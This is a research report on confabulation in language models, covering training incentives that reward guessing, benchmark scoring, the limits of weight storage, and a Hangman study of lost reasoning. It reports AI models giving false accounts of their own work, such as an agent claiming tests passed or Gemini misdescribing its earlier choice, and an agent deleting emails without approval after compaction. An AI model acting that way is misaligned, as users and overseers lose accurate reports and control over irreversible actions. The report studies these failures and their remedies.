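# Giving language models a source of truth outside the context window: architectural remedies for confabulation

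## What is confabulation, and what can a language model check its statements against?

Large language models, the programs behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude, work by continuing text. Sometimes the text they produce is fluent and specific but false, such as a ruling that no court issued or a report of a saved file that does not exist. Most researchers call this "hallucination". This report uses a term that a smaller group prefers, "confabulation", which in psychiatry describes patients filling gaps in memory with invented stories. Here it means a false or unsupported statement that a model produces as if it knew or remembered it.

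Developers mostly try to reduce confabulation through training. But when a model produces a sentence, it can draw only on its weights, which were set in training, and the text in its context window. If the answer is in neither, better training can at most get the model to say it doesn't know. Another body of work therefore proposes giving the model a lasting record, separate from its weights and context window, that it can consult while it generates text.

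### How a model produces text

The model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given the tokens so far, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary as the next one:

$$p(x_{t+1} \mid x_1, \dots, x_t; \theta)$$

The $x$'s are tokens, and $\theta$ stands for the weights, the billions of numbers that are set during training and stay fixed in ordinary use. Software picks one token according to these probabilities, adds it to the end of the text and runs the model again, repeating this until the answer is complete. No step looks anything up, and the process is the same whether a continuation is true or merely likely. Because of the statistics of training, a likely continuation is sometimes false.

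A language model stores its general knowledge about the world in its weights. *AI Meets Brain* (Liang, Li and colleagues, 2025), a survey of memory in AI systems, describes this knowledge as probability distributions, with no exact record of any single fact. The weights also hold no information from after training ended.

A model's context is the text available to it, and the context window is the maximum amount of that text, measured in tokens, that the model can take into account. According to OpenAI's developer documentation, the input, the output and the reasoning trace (the intermediate text that many models generate before an answer) all count toward this limit.

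Attention is the operation by which one position in the text draws on the others. For each token, a layer of the network computes three lists of numbers: a query, a key and a value. It then compares the current token's query $q$ with the key $k_i$ of every token up to that point, and turns the results into shares $a_i$ that add up to one:

$$a_i = \frac{\exp(q \cdot k_i/\sqrt{d})}{\sum_j \exp(q \cdot k_j/\sqrt{d})}, \qquad \text{output} = \sum_i a_i v_i$$

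Here $d$ is the length of the query and key lists. A token whose key matches the query well gets a large share, so its value $v_i$ contributes more to the layer's output. The keys and values of earlier tokens stay the same as the text grows, so the software stores them in the key-value cache instead of recomputing them at every step. Liang and colleagues reasonably class this cache as working memory, but everything in it can be recomputed from the same text and weights, so it can't serve as a check on either.

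A plain model keeps nothing between conversations. OpenAI describes each request as "independent and stateless", and developers who follow Anthropic's *Using the Messages API* send the full conversation history with every request by default. A chatbot appears to remember the previous turn because it has just received that turn again. Both companies now offer to manage the history on their own servers, which saves developers some work but changes little for the model. When a developer links a new request to an earlier response at OpenAI, the company still counts and bills every earlier token in the chain as input.

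### A word from psychiatry

*Stranger than Fiction*, a paper on everyday confabulation, describes Henry, a patient with frontal brain damage and impaired memory. He correctly reports that he is married and has four children, but when asked how long he has been married, he says four months. The true figure is thirty years. Asked how he could have four children after four months of marriage, he says he adopted them, which is also false. Henry fills a gap in his memory with something plausible given what he does know, without intending to deceive, and when challenged, he invents something else that fits.

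*Hallucination or Confabulation?* (Smith, Greaves and Panch, 2023) argues for applying the word "confabulation" to language models. A hallucination is a perception without a stimulus, but a language model perceives nothing, and its errors look more like mistaken reconstructions from learned patterns. The paper concedes that fewer people know the term. *Confabulation* (Sui, Duede and colleagues, 2024) also notes in the term's favour that it is more neutral towards people with mental illness, and that healthy people confabulate too, for instance when they retell a story and invent details without meaning to. *Does ChatGPT need a psychiatrist?* (de Boer, Ciampelli and colleagues, 2026) agrees about text models but keeps "hallucination" for speech-recognition software, which receives a signal and sometimes transcribes words that nobody spoke. The paper adds that patients and models behave similarly,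 since both fill gaps and tend towards a coherent story, but that the underlying mechanisms have little in common.

Researchers have not settled on the word "confabulation". Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, cite a study in which 40.46% of researchers preferred "fabrication". Two groups that use "confabulation" define it in opposing ways. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* defines a confabulation as an answer that is both wrong and arbitrary, meaning that it changes with irrelevant details such as the random seed. Its example is a question about the target of the cancer drug Sotorasib. Given identical instructions, a model sometimes answers KRAS G12C, which is right, and sometimes KRAS G12D, which is wrong. Kim and colleagues reserve the word for confident errors that survive every rewording of the question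 and every change of sampling settings they try. By their test the Sotorasib error is not a confabulation, because some runs produce the right answer. They call it a "semantic illusion" instead. The broad definition above covers both kinds of error.

It also includes the words "or unsupported" because a confabulation can be true by luck. Bernecker (2017) argues in *A Causal Theory of Mnemonic Confabulation* that an invented memory is a confabulation because it lacks the right causal history, even if it turns out to be true. The person's seeming to remember does not depend, in the proper way, on a stored representation of the past. The same applies to a model that outputs the right date by a lucky guess, and its user has no reason to expect the next date to be right.

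### Statements about the world, and statements about the model's own past

The wrong sotorasib answer is a false statement about the world that could be checked against a pharmacology reference. Some runs get it right, so the weights evidently contain some of the answer.

Other confabulations concern what the model itself said, did or decided. For example, a coding agent (a model that runs in a loop with tools such as a file editor) might report that it ran the tests and all of them passed, when it ran none. The model could check this claim against the transcript, if the whole transcript is still in the context, or against a log that another program kept. Reference works don't record what the agent did, and neither do the model's weights, since training ended before the work began.

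### What would count as a check

Reading a statement more closely is a poor way to check whether it is true. *A neurophenomenological model for the role of the hippocampus in temporal consciousness* describes a patient, MG, who told a radiologist that he had come to the hospital that day to accompany a friend. He said the friend's neurologist had noticed that MG had problems too and had sent him for a scan. The friend did not exist, but the radiologist suspected nothing because the story was plausible and contained no sign that it was invented. Someone with the admissions list could have seen at once that it was false.

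Hallucinated text doesn't read worse than true text. Sui and colleagues scored dialogue responses for narrativity, roughly how much a text resembles a story. On all three of their benchmarks, responses labeled as hallucinations scored higher on average than truthful ones. The averages were 0.620 against 0.518 on one benchmark, but only 0.655 against 0.638 on another. Many of the responses came from people or from models now long out of date, so the sizes of these differences mean little for current systems.

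*Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success* (Chacón Sartori, 2026) distinguishes coherence from grounding. A reader can judge coherence from the text alone, but grounding requires a comparison with facts outside it. In one experimental setting, models often chose actions that worked while giving the wrong account of why they worked, a gap of 31 percentage points. In the other, the gap ran the opposite way, with accurate diagnoses but ineffective actions. The explanations stayed coherent in both. The paper covers only these two settings and leaves open whether the pattern holds elsewhere.

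So a check needs something outside the statement. In this report, ground truth means a record whose content comes from something other than the model's present generation, such as a source document, a sensor or a log. Theorists sometimes use a stricter definition, as in the proofs that Cossio (2025) summarises in *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models*, where ground truth is a function that returns the one correct output for every possible input. Nobody can build such a function for the real world. A record can be wrong, since sensors drift and textbooks contain errors, but it can still serve as a check because its content does not come from the statement being checked.

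### Why text in the context window may not qualify

The context is sometimes that record. For example, a contract that a user pastes in is ground truth for questions about what the contract contains. But the model receives the context as a string of tokens, and nothing in the string can guarantee that it is accurate.

The text in a model's context window may be wrong. De Boer and colleagues give the example of a prompt that asks the model to explain why vaccines cause autism, which presupposes a falsehood and makes a confident false answer more likely. Someone else may also have written text that appears under the model's own name. Anthropic lets developers write earlier "assistant" messages, so a line such as "I have checked the invoice" can appear as Claude's even though Claude never wrote it and nobody checked the invoice.

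Some of the earlier text may also be missing from the context. Anthropic's *Context windows* mentions that some chat interfaces drop the oldest text as new text arrives. An option in Anthropic's *Context editing* clears old tool results, such as the contents of files, from the history before the prompt reaches the model. An agent's conclusions from a file can then remain in the context after the file's text has gone.

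Even when the text in its context is complete and correct, a language model becomes less accurate as the context grows longer. This effect is called "context rot", and *Slipstream* (2026) cites reported drops in accuracy of 13.9% to 85%.

### Compaction

Compaction is the most drastic change to a context. It replaces the older part with a shorter summary so that work can continue. In the service described in Anthropic's *Compaction overview*, Claude writes the summary, and developers can substitute their own instructions if the default summary drops something that a later turn needs. *Parallel Context Compaction for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Serving* (2026) reports that compaction removes 90 to 99% of the tokens, with no guarantee that two runs will keep the same information. *Context Compaction Theory* (2026) explains that whatever the summary leaves out no longer reaches the model in later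 steps of the session.

*Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) reports how many rules agents lost through compaction. The agents had a goal and three rules to follow. The goal and their progress survived compaction because the agents could reread their files. The rules existed only in the context, and on average about one of the three was missing after the first compaction and about two after the tenth.

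In an example from *Lost in Context Compaction* (2026), a user asks an agent to deal with some emails and sets a condition about approval. The summary of the conversation drops the condition and changes the task to deleting promotional and spam messages. When the user tells the agent to carry on, it deletes ten emails without approval. As *Beyond Compaction* (2026) puts it, errors in a summary "are not detectable from the compacted context alone". A person may not be able to find them either, because the compacted item that OpenAI's service returns is encrypted and not intended for human readers.

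The full transcript may survive on disk, but the model can check the summary against it only if someone has built a way for the model to read it. The difference between what happened to the files and what happened to the rules is a modest argument for external memory, though it concerns whether information survives more than whether it is accurate. Such a store may also be only partly independent of the context, since an agent that takes notes from a faulty context writes faulty notes.

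### Remedies in the weights and remedies around them

A training-based remedy changes the model's weights, for example by training it on cases where it should abstain, either by saying "I don't know" or by declining to answer. An architectural remedy changes what the model can read or what may reach the output. Developers might add a search step that places documents in the context, or a filter that lets a figure through only if it matches a record. If a user asks for this morning's reading on a particular gas meter, training can get the model to say it doesn't know, but the model needs access to the reading to give the correct number.

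These labels are not standard. Cossio lists both retrieval and fine-tuning as "architectural" strategies, although fine-tuning is further training of the weights. Many systems combine architectural remedies with training, because a model often needs training before it can use a search tool or a memory well.

Testing can partly settle which remedy an error needs, and Kim and colleagues have a procedure for it. They ask the model the same question in about ten phrasings that add no information. If any phrasing produces the right answer, the knowledge was accessible, and changing the prompt or sampling settings may be enough. If none does, and the answers never express doubt, the knowledge is probably absent or out of reach, and the likely remedies are retraining or an external source. The share of errors in this second group is an upper bound on the share caused by inaccessible knowledge, since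 another phrasing might have worked.

Few researchers run this kind of test before concluding that a model needs external knowledge. In one part of their audit, Kim and colleagues examined 91 papers on hallucination. They found that 15% concluded that models need external knowledge, and most of those (11% of the 91) had never tried a different phrasing, instruction or decoding setting. Part of the published case for external sources may therefore rest on errors that one of these changes would have fixed. When the same researchers re-evaluated 14 published methods on two models, the errors that do seem to need an external source were the hardest kind to correct, even with external knowledge.

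## How far can training alone reduce confabulation?

Developers first pretrain a language model to predict the next token across a very large body of text, then adjust its weights in post-training so that it answers questions helpfully and, ideally, abstains when it doesn't know. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that pretraining makes some false statements nearly unavoidable, and that post-training fails to remove them largely because of how the field grades its models. The four researchers, three of whom worked at OpenAI, published a revised version in *Nature* as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026). If they are right, better training could remove a good share of confabulation without any external memory.

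Kalai and his coauthors use his birthday as a running example. They asked DeepSeek-V3, an openly available model, to give the date only if it knew it. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong.

### From generating statements to classifying them

Kalai and colleagues exclude one obvious possible cause of errors, false text in the training data, by assuming that every training text is true. The model in their analysis still produces errors.

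They get there by comparing two tasks. One is generating statements. The other is a yes-or-no task, "Is this statement valid?", in which half the examples are true statements drawn from the training distribution and half are errors picked at random from all the plausible false ones. Any language model can do the second task without further training, because it already assigns a probability to every statement. If there are $|E|$ possible errors, one counts a statement as valid when the model gives it a probability above $1/|E|$, and as an error otherwise. The two tasks are then related by

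$$\text{err} \;\ge\; 2\,\text{err}_{\text{iiv}} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta$$

Here err is the probability that a generated statement is false, $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$ is the error rate on the "is it valid?" task, and $|V|$ is the number of valid statements. The last term, $\delta$, is the difference between the total probability that the model places on the statements above the threshold and the total that the training distribution places on them.

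The proof considers the classifier's two kinds of error. If the classifier accepts a false statement, the model must have given that statement a probability above the threshold of $1/|E|$. The statement makes up only $1/(2|E|)$ of the classification examples, so it adds at least twice as much to the generation error rate as to the classification error rate. If the classifier rejects true statements, the model has put too little probability on them, and the missing probability must go to other statements. True statements below the threshold can hold at most $|V|/|E|$ in total, and $\delta$ limits how much can move above the threshold. The rest goes to false statements.

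For birthdays both correction terms are small. Each person has 364 wrong dates and one right one, so $|V|/|E|$ is close to zero. Pretraining also keeps $\delta$ low, because if the model placed too much or too little probability above the threshold, a simple rescaling would improve its predictions, and training makes such improvements. Kalai and colleagues treat a small $\delta$ as a weak form of calibration, meaning that a forecaster's probabilities match how often things happen. So where nothing distinguishes true statements from false ones, the classifier does little better than chance, and a calibrated model generates mostly errors.

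A program that outputs "I don't know" to everything makes no errors. Very little of the training text consists of "I don't know", so the program's $\delta$ is enormous and the bound doesn't rule it out. The theorem therefore allows a model without errors, provided that the model departs from the distribution it was fitted to, which is what post-training is designed to make it do.

### The birthday bound, with numbers

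Birthdays are arbitrary facts because nothing else about a person predicts them. If the training text never gives someone's birthday, the model can't work it out. Kalai and colleagues estimate how often this will happen using a method that goes back to Alan Turing. In this method, the chance that the next item in a sample is new is roughly the share of items seen exactly once so far.

For example, suppose that the training text contains 100 million statements of birthdays, and that 20 million of them concern people whose birthday appears nowhere else. The "singleton rate" $s$ is then 20%. About 20% of further birthday questions from the same source will concern people whose birthday the text never gave, and on those a guess is right once in 365 times. For $N$ training examples, the theorem puts the error rate, with at least 99% probability, at

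$$\text{err} \;\ge\; s - \frac{2}{364} - \frac{35 + 6\ln N}{\sqrt{N}} - \delta$$

With $s = 0.20$, $N = 10^8$ and $\delta = 0$, the lower bound is $0.20 - 0.005 - 0.015$, or about 18%. Kalai and colleagues round this to "at least 20%", which is fair for very large samples. With a million examples, the third term grows to about 0.12 and the guaranteed minimum error rate drops below 8%. They also prove that some calibrated method achieves an error rate of about 20.1% in the 100-million case, so the bound is nearly as strong as it could be.

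The errors in this bound come from birthdays the model never saw. The model could memorize every birthday it saw once, and these singletons serve only to estimate how many birthdays it never saw. The bound also assumes a stylized setting, with one fixed way to write each fact and test questions that follow the same distribution as the training text. Users may well ask about obscure people more or less often than web pages mention them.

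Country capitals fit the theory well. They appear many times in the training data, so their singleton rate is about zero, and models rarely get them wrong. But models are notorious for inventing references to publications, even though a paper's title usually appears on several web pages and the bound therefore predicts few errors. In the *Nature* version, Kalai and colleagues suggest that neural networks are a poor way to represent such titles, and say that a database of titles would be more reliable.

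A better model can fix other errors without being given new facts. DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten trials when asked how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK". DeepSeek-R1, a model from the same company that writes a reasoning trace before answering, spelled the word out letter by letter and gave the correct answer, 1.

### Why guessing survives post-training

Most benchmarks award one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an "I don't know", so even a wild guess has a higher expected score than abstaining. Kalai and colleagues examined ten influential benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for abstention. The tenth, WildBench, might still rate an abstention below an answer with factual errors. Developers choose data, methods and finished models partly by these scores, so a training method that replaces guesses with abstentions can appear to make a model worse.

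Two OpenAI models show the effect on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. Kalai and colleagues tested each model twice, first with the question alone and then with a note saying that only correct answers would earn credit, so the model should make its best guess.

| Model | Prompt | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | Question only | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
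| o4-mini | Question only | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini | Question and note | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |
| o4-mini | Question and note | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |

On the bare questions, o4-mini has higher accuracy than GPT-5-mini, although it gives nearly four times as many wrong answers. With the note, GPT-5-mini is slightly ahead. It scored lower on the bare questions because it abstained, which a leaderboard of accuracy alone would not show.

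The usual remedy is to penalize wrong answers. Say a correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer costs $t/(1-t)$ points, for some threshold $t$ between 0 and 1. A model whose answer has probability $p$ of being right can expect

$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t}$$

points from answering. This is better than abstaining when it is above zero. Multiplying by $1-t$ gives $p(1-t) > (1-p)t$, and after cancelling $pt$ on both sides, $p > t$. So the best policy is to answer only when confidence exceeds $t$. A threshold of 50% corresponds to a penalty of 1 point, 75% to 3 points and 90% to 9 points. (The 2025 version prints 2 points for the 75% case, which is a slip.) A threshold of zero is ordinary accuracy scoring.

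Penalties of this kind are old, and some university entrance exams use them. Kalai and colleagues add that the question should state the penalty, so that a model can guess when the penalty for an error is small and abstain when it is large. They also want mainstream benchmarks to adopt stated penalties, because separate tests for hallucination have had little influence on which models developers prefer. Their account of the incentives is plausible, but the benchmark survey can't show how much of today's confabulation those incentives cause.

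### How well can a model tell what it knows?

The confidence rule can only help if a model can estimate whether its answer is right, and models do carry some information about this. Kalai and colleagues cite *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath et al., 2022) as evidence that a model's internal activations help predict whether its answer is accurate. They also reprint OpenAI's calibration plots for GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions, which show that the pretrained model's probabilities matched its success rate well and that reinforcement learning made the match worse. Post-training can therefore damage this signal, but a different kind of post-training might preserve it.

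On bare SimpleQA questions, GPT-5-mini was right on about 43% of those it chose to answer. When the note pushed it to guess, it answered roughly an additional 62% of the whole set, but the share of all questions it got right rose by less than 6 points, so the extra guesses were right only about 9% of the time. The model had mostly abstained on questions it would have got wrong, which is good evidence that abstention can be selective. However, the comparison with o4-mini is not a controlled experiment in abstention training, since the two models differ in other ways.

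In February 2026 Kalai and colleagues tested another signal, agreement between repeated answers, on four leading models. Each model answered every SimpleQA question twice and judged whether its two answers were consistent. If it judged them inconsistent, the system output "I don't know". The rates below are calculated from the published average scores and may be off by a point because of rounding.

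| Model | Correct / wrong / abstained | The same with the consistency check |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% / 28% / 1% | 61% / 9% / 30% |
| GPT-5 | 49% / 44% / 7% | 42% / 14% / 44% |
| Grok 4 | 49% / 47% / 4% | 36% / 15% / 49% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% / 30% / 33% | 34% / 20% / 46% |

The check cut wrong answers by about two thirds for three of the models and by a third for Claude Opus 4.5, which already abstained often. It also lowered every model's share of correct answers, from 3 points for Claude to 13 for Grok. The result shows, without any change to the weights, that the models' own outputs contain enough information to remove many errors. A training method could in principle teach a model to use that information in a single pass, though this result doesn't test that.

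The same experiment also shows that these models are far from following the confidence rule. When the question included the scoring rule, the models abstained more as the threshold rose, with one exception. Yet at the thresholds equivalent to penalties of 3 and 9 points, all four had negative scores on the penalty scale, which is worse than if they had answered "I don't know" every time.

Accuracy has been rising too. On SimpleQA Verified, Google's cleaned-up version of the benchmark, Google DeepMind (2025) reported 54.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 72.1% for its successor, Gemini 3 Pro. The benchmark tests what a model can recall from its weights, so this gain reflects better recall, not just more caution. However, none of these percentages describes everyday use. Epoch AI's *SimpleQA Verified* explains that the question writers chose questions that were difficult for GPT-4, and that a later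 round of filtering favoured questions that were hard for several newer models.

AA-Omniscience, another factual benchmark, reports a separate "hallucination rate" that covers only the questions a model failed to answer correctly. According to the website Live in the Future, GPT-5.5 has an accuracy of 57% and a hallucination rate of 86%, compared with hallucination rates of 50% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 36% for Claude Opus 4.7. These numbers are secondhand and deserve less weight than the SimpleQA runs, but they also suggest that leading models differ a great deal in how often they guess.

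### Abstaining doesn't supply the fact

Replacing a wrong answer with an abstention is usually an improvement, and in medicine or law it may be most of what matters. But GPT-5-mini left 63% of the SimpleQA questions unanswered, though all of them had answers. Putting more facts into the weights would be one way to answer more of them.

Weights have a limited capacity, however. Houliston, Odonnat and colleagues (2025), in *Provable Benefits of In-Tool Learning for Large Language Models*, prove this with a counting argument. They define a fact as a name, an attribute and a value, such as a person, "birthplace" and "Germany". A model with $P$ parameters (individual weights) of $b$ bits each has at most $2^{bP}$ possible settings. Two databases that differ in even one value demand different answers, so a model needs a different setting for each possible database. If there are $n$ names, and attribute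 $a$ can take $|V_a|$ values, then

$$P \;\ge\; \frac{n}{b}\sum_{a}\log_2 |V_a|$$

The number of parameters must therefore grow in proportion to the number of facts, assuming any combination of values is possible. When facts follow patterns, for example because family members share a birthplace, a model can compress them and needs fewer parameters. The researchers confirmed this in an experiment.

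Houliston and colleagues' main experiments used invented people, each with a birthplace (7 options), a birth date (16,800), an address (213) and an occupation (100). That makes about 31 bits per person, or just under 8 bits per fact. They cite an earlier estimate that language models store around 2 bits per parameter in practice, which would mean about 4 parameters per fact. They trained very small models, with between 2,000 and 600,000 parameters, and looked for the smallest that could recall 95% of the facts. Each additional fact required about 8 parameters, which is twice the estimate but of the same order of magnitude.

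Other models in the experiment learned to write a query to a database and copy the result into the answer. Up to about 1,000 facts, the required model size still grew with the number of facts, because the models memorized them despite having the database. Beyond that, the required size stopped growing, and the models could handle databases whose contents they had never seen. A second theorem explains why a fixed size can be enough. The model only has to recognize which attribute the question concerns, write the matching query, copy the name into it, and copy the returned value into the answer. Houliston and colleagues construct a network of at most eight layers that does this, and its size depends on the number of attributes but not on the number of names or values.

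If 8 parameters per fact held at every scale, which is a bold assumption, a model with 100 billion parameters could store about 12 billion such facts. That is a high ceiling, even though reaching it would leave no parameters for grammar or reasoning. When a leading model gets an obscure birthday wrong, a more likely reason than limited capacity is that the training text gave the date rarely or never. Capacity matters more for records that keep growing, such as the logs of every machine in a factory.

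Adding facts to a finished model is harder than the counting argument would lead one to expect. Houliston and colleagues also fine-tuned six existing models, with 135 million to 8 billion parameters, on between 500 and 50,000 of the invented facts. Memorizing the facts lowered the models' scores on HellaSwag, a test in which a model picks the most plausible continuation of a text. Small models' scores fell the most, and even larger models' scores fell after about 10,000 facts. Training the same models to query a database left their scores almost unchanged, and they learned the query format in fewer than 20 training steps. However, each answer that used lookup required extra text and an outside call, and training was sometimes slightly unstable.

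A model can also memorize a sentence without being able to use what it states. *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) describes experiments that wrote invented facts into Qwen3 models and then made 20 to 100 further additions. Models trained on one bare statement of a fact could recite it but did much worse on questions that required using it. Training on varied restatements narrowed this gap from 27.4 to 5.4 points. But this method requires someone to have the fact, write many versions of it and retrain the model, and no one will do that for a meter reading taken this morning or for what an agent did an hour ago.

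Houliston and colleagues study lookup under favourable conditions, in which the database always contains the right value and the questions follow a strict template. Their second theorem shows that a suitable network exists, but not that training will find it. Within these limits, the results are a sound argument that looking facts up scales better than memorizing them. Ordinary documents are messier, and a search over them may return the wrong passage or nothing.

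### Is confabulation inevitable?

Some researchers think that no amount of training can eliminate confabulation. In *How Large Language Models are Designed to Hallucinate*, Ackermann and Emanuilov (2025) attribute it to the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Drawing on the philosopher Martin Heidegger, they argue that a transformer relates words only to other words and has no contact with the world those words describe. Because it must always produce another token, they write, it "has no option to suspend, defer, or abstain".

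This is roughly right for single tokens, but not for statements. "I don't know" is also a sequence of tokens, and GPT-5-mini abstained on 63% of the SimpleQA questions. Ackermann and Emanuilov anticipate something like this reply. One of their example prompts is about how Aristotle's philosophy benefited from what he learned from Galileo, who lived many centuries later. They concede that current models are less likely to accept the false premise, but say that training and retrieval only hide the defect, so that it reappears elsewhere. Models do still make errors, and nothing in next-token prediction compares a statement with the world. That explains why a model can confabulate, but it doesn't show that a model must do so at any particular rate.

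Kalai and colleagues also describe two mathematical versions of the claim, by Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2024) and by Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas (2025). Both prove that, for broad classes of languages, a model that generalizes beyond its training data will either produce some invalid statements or fail to produce the full range of valid ones. Such a model can therefore avoid errors, but only by leaving out some valid statements.

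Kalai and colleagues give an extreme example of a system that avoids confabulation by declining to answer most questions. It appears under the heading "Hallucinations are inevitable only for base models", meaning models that have had only pretraining, and consists of a question-answer database and a calculator. It answers a fixed set of questions, such as the chemical symbol for gold, and well-formed sums such as 3 + 8, and outputs "I don't know" to everything else. If its database is correct, it never confabulates, so confabulation is not inevitable for every possible system. *Why language models hallucinate*, OpenAI's summary of the work, reaches the same conclusion because models can abstain, and adds that accuracy will never reach 100% because some questions have no available answer.

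The example is odd support for training, though, because the system's correct answers come entirely from a database and a calculator. Its abstentions don't depend on an estimate of confidence either, because it abstains whenever the database has no entry and the question isn't a sum. The remedy is purely architectural, so the passage is evidence that confabulation isn't inevitable, but it supports using an external record more than it supports training. It doesn't show that a model with a record can be free of errors and keep its general abilities, since the system in the example lacks nearly all of those abilities.

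A model with access to a record still needs abstention training. Kalai and colleagues point out that their argument about grading applies equally to models that can search. When a search finds nothing useful, a model that earns points only for correct answers still does best by guessing.

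## Why do models invent accounts of what they themselves said, did or decided?

Suppose a model picks a number in its reasoning trace and the software then deletes the trace. The number is no longer in the context, and it was never in the weights, but if a user asks for it, the model will often give one anyway. *LLMs Can't Play Hangman* (Baldelli, Zouaq and colleagues, 2026) studies this situation with a word game.

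In Hangman, the host picks a secret word, shows a blank for each letter, and fills in the letters that the player guesses correctly. In November 2025 the researchers asked Gemini 3 to host a game through its ordinary chat interface, which displays a summary of the model's reasoning. In the first turn, the summary showed Gemini choosing "GALAXY", and Gemini displayed six blanks. The player then asked whether the word contained an A. In its reasoning for the second turn, Gemini took the word to be "JUNGLE", and it answered that there was no A.

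GALAXY has two. According to Baldelli and colleagues, standard chat interfaces discard the reasoning trace after each turn, so by the second turn the model could read the six blanks and the question but not the word it had chosen. It chose another word that fitted.

The player then asked Gemini to be honest about whether the word was written down anywhere. Gemini correctly answered that it wasn't, and said it had been checking guesses against any word that could fit the board rather than one specific word. But the summary for the previous turn shows that it had settled on JUNGLE. Its explanation was therefore also partly a confabulation, about a turn whose reasoning was no longer available to it either. ChatGPT (running GPT-5.1) and Claude (running Sonnet 4.5) also claimed to have a word, answered the question about the A, and retracted the claim when challenged. These examples illustrate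 the problem but do not measure it, because there was only one conversation per product and the challenge largely determined the answer.

### Can any model play without keeping the word?

Baldelli and colleagues argue that a better model wouldn't help as long as it reads only the public conversation. They define a "public-only" agent as one whose reply $y_t$ depends on nothing except the conversation so far, $H_{t-1}$, and the player's new message, $x_t$:

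$$y_t \sim \pi(\cdot \mid H_{t-1}, x_t)$$

A good host has to meet two conditions. Secrecy, which the paper calls "public underdetermination", requires that at least one other word still fit everything in the conversation until the player's guesses determine the word. Consistency, or "hidden-state consistency", requires that, for some fixed secret $s$, every reply be the one the rules dictate for $s$, written $\mathcal{R}(s, H_{t-1}, x_t)$. According to the theorem, no public-only agent can guarantee both.

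For the proof, take a three-letter board with an A in the middle, so that CAT and HAM both fit. The player guesses T. If the secret is CAT, the agent hosting the game must fill in the last blank, and if it is HAM, the agent must say there is no T. But the conversation is the same in both cases, so the agent's reply has the same probabilities in both, even if it chooses at random. It therefore can't be certain to answer correctly in both cases.

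The proof has a gap. A host that always plays CAT would meet both conditions as the paper words them. It reads only the public conversation, its replies are always right for CAT, and nobody can tell from the conversation that the word is CAT until the guesses show it. The proof fails here because it needs both CAT and HAM to be possible secrets, and this host could never pick HAM. A host could also vary its word between games by counting the characters in the player's opening message and taking the dictionary entry with that number, then repeating the calculation at every turn. An appendix to the paper comes close to this point, noting that a model which always takes the most probable token would always pick the same secret from a fixed prompt.

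Even a host that never chose a word can look consistent within a single game, as long as some word fits all its answers.

The theorem does hold for a secret that the host chooses independently of the conversation, for example by a random draw inside a reasoning trace. Once the trace is gone, nothing the host can read depends on the draw. The same reasoning also limits how often such a host can get a reply right:

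$$\Pr(\text{right reply}) \;\le\; \max_{y} \sum_{w \,:\, \mathcal{R}(w, H_{t-1}, x_t) = y} P(w \mid H_{t-1})$$

$P(w \mid H_{t-1})$ is the probability that the secret is $w$, given the conversation so far. The sum adds up this probability for all the words that require the same reply $y$, and the host's best choice is the reply with the largest total. Suppose CAT, HAT, HAM and JAM are equally likely. A guess of T splits them into two pairs, so the host is right at most half the time. If it fills in the T, a guess of H then splits CAT from HAT. The chance that both replies match the original draw falls to a quarter, the same as the chance of guessing the word outright, and more training can't raise it.

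Many questions people ask an agent about its own past are like the random draw, not the host that always plays CAT, because nobody can work out the answers again from the opening request. Which of two designs the agent preferred an hour ago, or what a test run returned, depended on sampled tokens and the state of a computer.

### What happened when models played

A host can get through a single game undetected without having chosen a secret word, so Baldelli and colleagues split each game into copies. After four turns, they asked the model in one copy to reveal its secret. In the others, they asked whether the secret was a particular word. The five words they tried all fitted the board, and one was the revealed word. The model passed if it said yes to the revealed word and no to the other four, and hadn't already given the secret away. Random answers to the five questions would succeed in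 about 1 in 32 games.

They tested four open models, two sizes of GPT-OSS and two of Qwen3, and ran 50 games for each combination of method, model and task. In a second task, the model played a patient with a hidden medical condition and answered questions about symptoms. The ranges below cover the four models.

| What the model could read | Hangman | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| The public conversation | 2–12% | 2–26% |
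| The conversation and notes from a retrieval memory (four systems) | 0–14% | 0–50% |
| The conversation and all its earlier reasoning | 82–98% | 16–82% |
| The conversation and private notes, rewritten when the model chose to | 12–78% | 14–50% |
| The conversation and private notes, with a fixed update step every turn | 76–100% | 18–96% |

The four retrieval memories are Mem0, A-Mem, LightMem and MemoryOS. They save notes about a conversation and retrieve relevant ones later. In a published example from Hangman, Mem0's notes record that the user wants to guess the letter H and has specified six lives, but not the secret word. Baldelli and colleagues conclude that retrieving text is different from maintaining a state. That's true of these systems as they ran them, but more plainly, a memory system can't retrieve information that was never saved to it. The experiment doesn't show how the four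 systems would perform if they also received the reasoning trace.

The fixed update step works because it records the secret word while that turn's reasoning is still available. After each reply, a second call gives the model the current notes, the conversation and the reasoning from that turn, and the model updates the notes. The notes typically list the secret word, the letters guessed and the lives remaining. They usually stay under 100 tokens, while the retained reasoning takes about ten times as much space. When the model had to decide whether to use its notes, it did worse in almost every case.

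The results are less clear on the diagnosis task than on Hangman. Qwen3-32B reached only 18% with the fixed update step and 16% with all of its reasoning retained, so lost reasoning can't have been its main problem. It often named the condition in the conversation, which counts as a failure. Qwen3-235B did better with its full reasoning (82%) than with the notes (56%). Oddly, GPT-OSS-120B passed 50% of the time with Mem0, close to its 54% with full reasoning, although Mem0 isn't built to save a secret that never appears in the conversation.

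That last figure may reflect the model repeatedly choosing the same answer, like the host that always plays CAT. When asked to pick a condition, GPT-OSS-120B strongly favoured sarcoidosis, so it could have picked sarcoidosis afresh in each copy and denied everything else. But this can't fully explain the result, because the model also had a favourite word in Hangman ("planet") and rarely passed there without notes. The paper doesn't test this explanation.

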